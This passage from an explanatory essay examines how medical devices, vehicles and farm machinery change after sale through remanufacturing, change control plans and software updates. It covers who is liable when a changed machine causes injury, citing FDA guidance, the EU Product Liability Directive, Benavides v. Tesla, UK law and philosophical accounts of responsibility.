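A remanufacturer has broadly the same duties as the original manufacturer. It must register with the FDA, report serious injuries and some malfunctions, and update the labelling. Unless the device is exempt, the remanufacturer also needs a quality system and must obtain marketing authorisation before starting the work.

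The distinction between servicing and remanufacturing matters in the dispute over independent repair. In its 2018 report to Congress, the FDA concluded that most of the complaints and incident reports it had received about inadequate "servicing" were about remanufacturing. Manufacturers can fairly cite this as evidence that some workshops go beyond repair. But the FDA also warns that a workshop can remanufacture a device unintentionally if it lacks the instructions for restoring the original specifications. Manufacturers can therefore cause this problem by withholding repair information.

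### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer that significantly changes its own device must normally submit the change to the FDA for review. Under a predetermined change control plan, however, the FDA authorises specified later changes when it authorises the device. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI.

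A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, the manufacturer's methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). A manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new application for each change the plan covers, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). A change outside the plan may still need one.

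Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of a device with a change control plan. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI in medical software, the FDA noted that the manufacturer had used the change control plan to incorporate future modifications, but did not list them. Users need that list to know which changes to expect. Caption Guidance only advises the person holding the ultrasound probe, so its mistakes are easier to catch than those of a machine that acts alone.

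The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on such plans gives a hypothetical example. Software in an intensive care unit reads a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects at least as many real emergencies. The manufacturer then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance. The plan does not cover that claim, so the manufacturer has to return to the FDA.

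A similar plan for an insulin pump could let the manufacturer retrain the dosing model on new data while keeping the maximum dose fixed. The manufacturer would need to submit a new application to extend the pump to an age group that the FDA had not considered.

### Frequent retraining

The main argument for advance approval is that it avoids delay. The FDA aims to decide its most common type of device application within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month would have two more versions ready before the FDA had decided on the first. The manufacturer would probably retrain less often, and patients would keep using a model with known weaknesses.

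Regulators have several safeguards for changes planned in advance. The manufacturer has to commit to its tests and pass marks before it sees the results, which makes it harder to excuse a model that performs poorly. The FDA can require a plan to include performance standards and a duty to notify it if the device does not work as intended. Under the AI Act, the original assessment must cover the planned changes.

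Critics can reply that the regulator has approved a procedure, not the model that patients will use. The manufacturer runs the tests, and nobody outside the company need see the results before release. Repeated updates also create a statistical problem. Suppose a manufacturer produces 12 unacceptable models in a year, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is:

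1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Small losses can also accumulate. A model that starts with an AUC-ROC of 0.95 and loses 0.02 in each of ten updates ends at 0.75. No single loss exceeds the suggested threshold of 0.03, but the final model is much worse than the one the regulator assessed.

Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon simulated rules for approving software updates in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2021). Models regularly deteriorated under simple rules that did not control the rate of errors across many updates. Rules that controlled this rate limited bad approvals and still let through most useful changes. However, the researchers assumed that the patients and the source of the data stayed the same, which is unlikely over the life of a real device.

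The problem is therefore a reason to improve the plans rather than reject them. A manufacturer should compare each new model with both the previous version and the one the regulator originally assessed. For remanufacturing, the FDA already recommends that a workshop judge the cumulative effect of its changes against the original device. The manufacturer should also use fresh test data, because engineers who reuse a test can gradually fit the model to it.

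Even a good plan works only if tests can reveal the relevant failures. A glucose sensor can check the results of an insulin dosing model every few minutes, so a few hundred users can provide a lot of evidence about ordinary doses. Severe low blood glucose is much rarer, so the maximum dose should stay outside the plan.

Advance approval would suit monthly retraining of a warehouse robot's route planner if a separate safety controller enforced a fixed speed limit and stopped the robot when somebody came too close. It would be much less suitable for the model that recognises people. Collisions between warehouse robots and people are rare, so a month of normal work might contain no situation in which a mistake would have hurt anyone. An independent body should test each new version of this model before it controls a robot near staff.

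## Who is responsible after a change

Approval does not settle who has to pay, or who deserves blame, when a changed machine injures somebody. Several decisions can contribute to one accident, and different people often make them:

- *Design.* An engineer chose how the machine would behave. Boeing, for example, let MCAS on the 737 MAX act on a single sensor.
- *Change.* A manufacturer, owner or repairer altered the machine, or left a known fault in place.
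- *Decision to operate.* Somebody sent the machine out in those conditions. Koopman's criticism that Waymo should have suspended its service sooner during the San Francisco power failure was about this decision.
- *Failure to intervene.* A driver, supervisor or remote worker had a working override and enough time to use it, but did not.

One person's mistake does not excuse another's. Under strict liability, the law can make a company pay for injuries from a defective machine even if its engineers were careful, so a duty to pay does not always imply blame.

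### Software under the EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies strict liability to software. An injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

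Under the directive, software counts as a product whether it comes inside a machine, arrives over a network or runs on a remote server. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. A volunteer who writes such code for a robot mower is therefore not liable, but a company that builds the code into the mowers it sells is liable.

Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence suited products that stay the same after sale better than tractors that receive new firmware every few months. The new directive removes it for defects that come from software, updates or connected services within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, even if it never does. A company that keeps the only signing key for a tractor's software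 will therefore find it hard to argue that the software is outside its control after the sale.

A manufacturer also cannot use the defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but a company that leaves a security flaw open may have to compensate anyone injured as a result. If a criminal exploits the flaw, that does not reduce what the company owes the victim. The company is not liable for the lack of an update if it supplied one and the owner failed to install it.

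The rule is least clear when support ends. A manufacturer that shuts down its update servers could argue that it has given up control and so is not responsible for later security gaps. Courts should be slow to accept this, since it would reward companies for abandoning machines that people still use.

Under the European Union directive, anyone who substantially modifies a machine outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is liable as a manufacturer, unless they prove that the defect lies in a part their modification did not affect. According to its explanatory text, repairers who make no substantial modification are not liable under the directive, although national negligence law can still apply to careless work.

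Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product-safety law. The Machinery Regulation's narrow test therefore also applies to liability for warehouse robots, and somebody who installs software that is worse at recognising people may avoid both strict liability and a new assessment. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the manufacturer's first risk assessment, and also creates or changes a hazard or increases the risk.

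Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. A walker hit by a driverless tractor can claim for a broken leg, but the farmer cannot claim for a barn that the tractor knocked down. Most claims expire ten years after the machine went on sale, and only a substantial modification restarts that period. If a small update to a twelve-year-old tractor injures somebody, they might have to argue that the update itself was a defective product.

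### When the directive applies

The directive covers products that go on sale or into service from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 made the start a day earlier. The 1985 directive still governs older machines, which for now are nearly all of them.

EU countries must write the directive into national law by the same date, and many are behind. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on 3 November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, 12 countries as under way and 13 as having made no significant progress. It does not list Germany as finished, although Germany published its law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability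 Directive* (2026).

If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, injured people generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can.

The directive does not apply in Britain. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software as a product under Britain's strict liability law. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year.

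### Altered machinery in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. Many states start from a rule in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law. Under that rule, a seller is liable for a dangerously defective product if it reaches the user without substantial change. Courts disagree about whether a manufacturer is still liable after a change it could have foreseen.

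New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). The manufacturer had built a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept hands away from the moulds. The operator's employer, which made strings of beads, cut a hole in the gate because it could not work efficiently with the gate intact. A 17-year-old operator's hand went through the hole and was caught in the moulds. The jury had assigned 40% of the fault to the manufacturer and 60% to the employer.

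The court overturned the verdict against the manufacturer. It held that a company that sells a safe machine is not responsible when somebody else substantially alters it and makes it dangerous, even if the company could have foreseen that an employer would do so. In 1998 the same court softened this position in *Liriano v. Hobart*, a case about a meat grinder without its guard, holding that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the dangers of a foreseeable alteration. Courts in many other states expect the design itself to allow for foreseeable alterations.

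The *Robinson* rule makes less sense for a connected machine. The maker of a moulding machine could not stop a customer from cutting a hole in it years later, but a tractor manufacturer may be able to detect unapproved firmware and warn the owner the same day. However, holding manufacturers responsible for every foreseeable modification would give them a strong reason to lock their machines more tightly. A duty to warn is a reasonable compromise because manufacturers can meet it without taking control away from the owner.

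In misuse, unlike alteration, the machine stays as the manufacturer built it but somebody uses it wrongly. Many American courts expect a design to account for predictable misuse. The EU directive does too, and its explanatory text gives the example of a machine user who loses concentration.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car was travelling at roughly 62 mph according to Electrek, or 65 mph according to Quimbee's case summary for law students, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*.

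Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians, according to Quimbee. But McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. Tesla argues that his recklessness caused the crash. The victims' side argues that Tesla misled him about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed, as reported in Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

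In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so the company owes about $243 million in total. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 November 2026 it was still urging the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026). No ruling has been reported.

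Punitive damages make up most of the award. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The second objection is a serious question for the court, but the first is weak, because punitive damages punish a company's own conduct, and a company can behave badly even if it caused only a third of the harm.

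The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million, which would cut the punitive damages by more than a third. The limit would change nothing if the court counts the full $129 million, because three times that is well above the $200 million in punitive damages.

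The verdict shows that a jury can divide responsibility between a careless driver and a manufacturer whose design made carelessness more likely. It does not bind other courts, and another jury could divide the fault differently. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensation, whereas a manufacturer liable under the EU directive owes the victim full compensation even if a driver's carelessness contributed.

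### The company and the driver in Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates the driver's responsibility from the company's more sharply. It covers vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person watching. Autopilot needs constant supervision, so the Act would not have protected McGee.

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the company that developed the car or its software. That company is ultimately responsible for keeping the vehicle up to the standard of the self-driving test, according to SCL's *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act*. The duty continues after the sale, so it also covers the effects of the company's updates. The authorisation must identify the self-driving features it is based on. If a company has authorisation for a motorway feature and sends out an update for city streets, the authorisation may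 not cover both.

The person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" when an authorised feature is driving and they are in a position to take control but have not. A user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of the way the car drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the authorities must take the matter up with the company. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. If the car signals the user to take over and they do not do so in the time allowed, their protection from driving offences ends.

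A licensed operator must oversee a robotaxi that has nobody ready to drive. The Act also changes the offences of tampering with a vehicle and fitting unsuitable parts, so owners and repairers have duties too.

These rules cover criminal offences and regulation. Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer must pay the victim first, which spares the victim a long dispute over software, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. If the owner made prohibited software changes, or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety, the insurer can refuse to cover the owner's own injuries. It must still pay an injured bystander, but can claim the money back from the owner.

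The 2024 Act's main protections are not yet in force. The government has aimed to bring them in during the second half of 2027.

### Tracing an accident to a change

Investigators need to know what software the machine was running, what it detected and what people told it to do. Usually, no single party has all of this information.

| Record | Use in an investigation | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
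| Software version and hash | Identifies the program that was running | The machine and the manufacturer's update server |
| Signature | Identifies who approved the program | The machine and the manufacturer |
| Settings history | Reveals a changed limit or a missed calibration | The machine and the repairer's service tool |
| Remote commands | Reveal who restricted or enabled the machine, and when | The manufacturer's or operator's server |
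| Override use | Gives the time when somebody braked or pressed stop | The safety controller or event recorder |
| Sensor logs | Record what the machine detected and how it responded | The machine for a short time; the manufacturer for anything uploaded |

A signature or hash can reveal a swapped file, but a log grows all day and needs another method. The machine can link the entries by including the digest of the previous entry in each new one. Suppose the entries are 12, 9 and 20, and a toy hash adds each to the previous digest and keeps the remainder after division by 33:

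12 → 12

12 + 9 = 21 → 21

21 + 20 = 41 → 8

If somebody later changes the first entry to 10, the final digest becomes 6 instead of 8. But whoever holds the log could recalculate the whole chain and present 6 as the original. The machine should therefore regularly send its latest digest to somebody independent, such as an insurer. Even then, the chain proves only that nobody altered the entries afterwards, not that the sensor readings were correct when they were recorded.

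Investigators can also get the order of events wrong if a machine's clocks disagree. If the clock in a tractor's safety controller is two seconds ahead of the one in its main computer, investigators may conclude that a worker pressed the stop button after a collision when they had pressed it before. A tractor travelling at 12 km/h covers 6.7 metres in two seconds.

To find out whether a change caused an accident, engineers can replay the sensor log through the old and new software and compare the results. This works well until the two versions act differently. After that, the old software would have put the machine somewhere else and its sensors would have recorded a different scene, so engineers have to rely on simulation.

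The manufacturer's control of the records was a serious problem in the Benavides case. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that the car had sent data about the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes. Tesla said it could not find the data, and the victims' lawyers hired a hacker who recovered it from the car's computer. Few injured people can afford such a specialist. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla over its conduct in the case, which she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to Electrek.

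The EU directive gives claimants more help. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the machine lacks logging equipment that the law requires. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. Germany's law also lets courts order suppliers, software providers and authorities to disclose records, though their refusal does not count against the manufacturer. A German court can have an independent expert examine source code or training data without showing it to the other side at first.

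### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that better records would always identify a responsible person. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. A manufacturer loses this knowledge and control when a machine keeps learning in use, because its behaviour comes to depend on experiences the engineers never saw. The owner cannot predict or control it either. Matthias concludes that society must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

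The usual objection is that someone still chose to release a machine whose behaviour they could not predict. A zookeeper who lets a tiger out cannot predict whom it will attack, but is plainly responsible for the attack. The objection is strong when the company knew the risk, but weaker when the company tested carefully and the machine failed in a way no reasonable test would have revealed. Even if nobody deserves blame, the victim can still receive compensation through strict liability.

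The responsibility gap that Matthias describes is also smaller for most fixed-purpose machines. Waymo, for example, supplies its cars' learned models and can test each one before release.

### Elish and the moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft they had mostly been monitoring.

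The idea fits the Lion Air crew well, since Boeing had not told them about MCAS, but it fits McGee poorly. He chose to look for his phone while pressing the accelerator, and he could have prevented the crash by watching the road.

Critics can fairly say that the concept identifies a danger without giving a way to measure it. Almost any operator can claim to have had too little control, so investigators need to establish what the person knew, how long they had and whether their override worked. Britain's user-in-charge rules will provide a test. If a car gives too little warning before the user must take over, the user could lose legal protection and be blamed for a failure they had little control over, as Elish describes.

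### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for people to have real control over a machine that acts without them.

*Tracking* requires the machine to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A tractor that slows down when somebody might be in danger meets this condition even if nobody is watching, because its designers and owner have good reason to want it to slow down. Having a person hold a remote control is not enough if the machine does not respond to the relevant reasons.

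*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the machine's design or use to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for it.

The account explains why a stop button may not provide much control. But people's reasons can conflict, as when a farmer wants to finish before it rains and a walker wants the tractor to go slowly, and tracking does not determine whose should prevail. Tracing can also be too easy to satisfy. A company could meet the condition by naming one well-informed safety manager, even if that person had no power to delay a release. It would be better to require the person to have authority as well as knowledge.

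### A declined update and a changed sensor

Suppose the owner of the driverless tractor from the earlier example declines the version 8 update, which slows its turns on slippery slopes, and keeps version 7. An independent repairer then replaces the wheel-slip sensor with one that fails to report slipping. On a wet morning, the tractor slides at the end of a row and breaks a walker's leg on a public path.

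Tests after the accident give these results:

| | Correct sensor | Repairer's sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | Turns at 12 km/h and slides | Turns at 12 km/h and slides |
| Version 8 | Turns at 8 km/h and holds | Turns at 12 km/h and slides |

The owner can correctly argue that version 8 would not have prevented the accident, because the sensor was wrong. The repairer can correctly argue that the right sensor would not have prevented it either, because version 7 does not use the sensor when setting the speed. Under the usual legal test, a person is responsible only if the accident would not have happened without their mistake, so testing each mistake separately excuses both people. Courts sometimes depart from this test in such cases, but they do not agree on how.

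The owner also chose to send the tractor out on a wet slope beside a public path after learning that it could slide there, and the walker would not have been hurt without that choice. If the update notice clearly described the danger, the owner deserves much of the blame. If the notice mentioned only "general improvements", or if version 8 also removed a useful function, the owner deserves less of the blame and the manufacturer more.

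Under the EU directive, the walker's best claim is against the manufacturer. Version 7 had the fault when the tractor was sold, so the manufacturer cannot say that the defect arose later. The earlier reports of sliding would be strong evidence that version 7 was defective, though the release of version 8 does not by itself prove it. The owner's and repairer's mistakes do not reduce what the manufacturer owes the walker, but national law may let it recover some of the money from them.

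The repairer's liability is less certain. Fitting an equivalent sensor would count as a repair, which the directive leaves to negligence law. Fitting a sensor that works differently could be a substantial modification, but it is unclear whether returning a customer's own tractor counts as supplying it commercially. The sensor made no difference in this accident. The repairer should still have tested it, and would have a much weaker defence if the owner had installed version 8.

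Suppose a farm worker was standing nearby with a remote stop button. If the tractor began to slide 5 metres from the walker, the worker had about 1.5 seconds to notice, press the button and stop the sliding tractor. Blaming the worker would be a clear case of Elish's moral crumple zone.

The difficulty here is that several people share the responsibility, and two of them can each show that their own mistake made no difference to the outcome. This is not Matthias's responsibility gap, because the manufacturer knew about the sliding, the owner could have learned of it, and the tractor had not learned by itself to turn too fast.

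Tracking identifies the failure more precisely. The tractor did not respond to its own slipping, which everyone involved had reason to care about. Installing version 8 without checking the sensor would not have fixed that failure. Tracing leads to the manufacturer's engineers, who understood the fault, and to the owner if the notice was clear. It may not lead to the repairer, who could have known the sensor well without knowing that version 8 relied on it. If the manufacturer had withheld that information, it would also share the blame for the bad repair.
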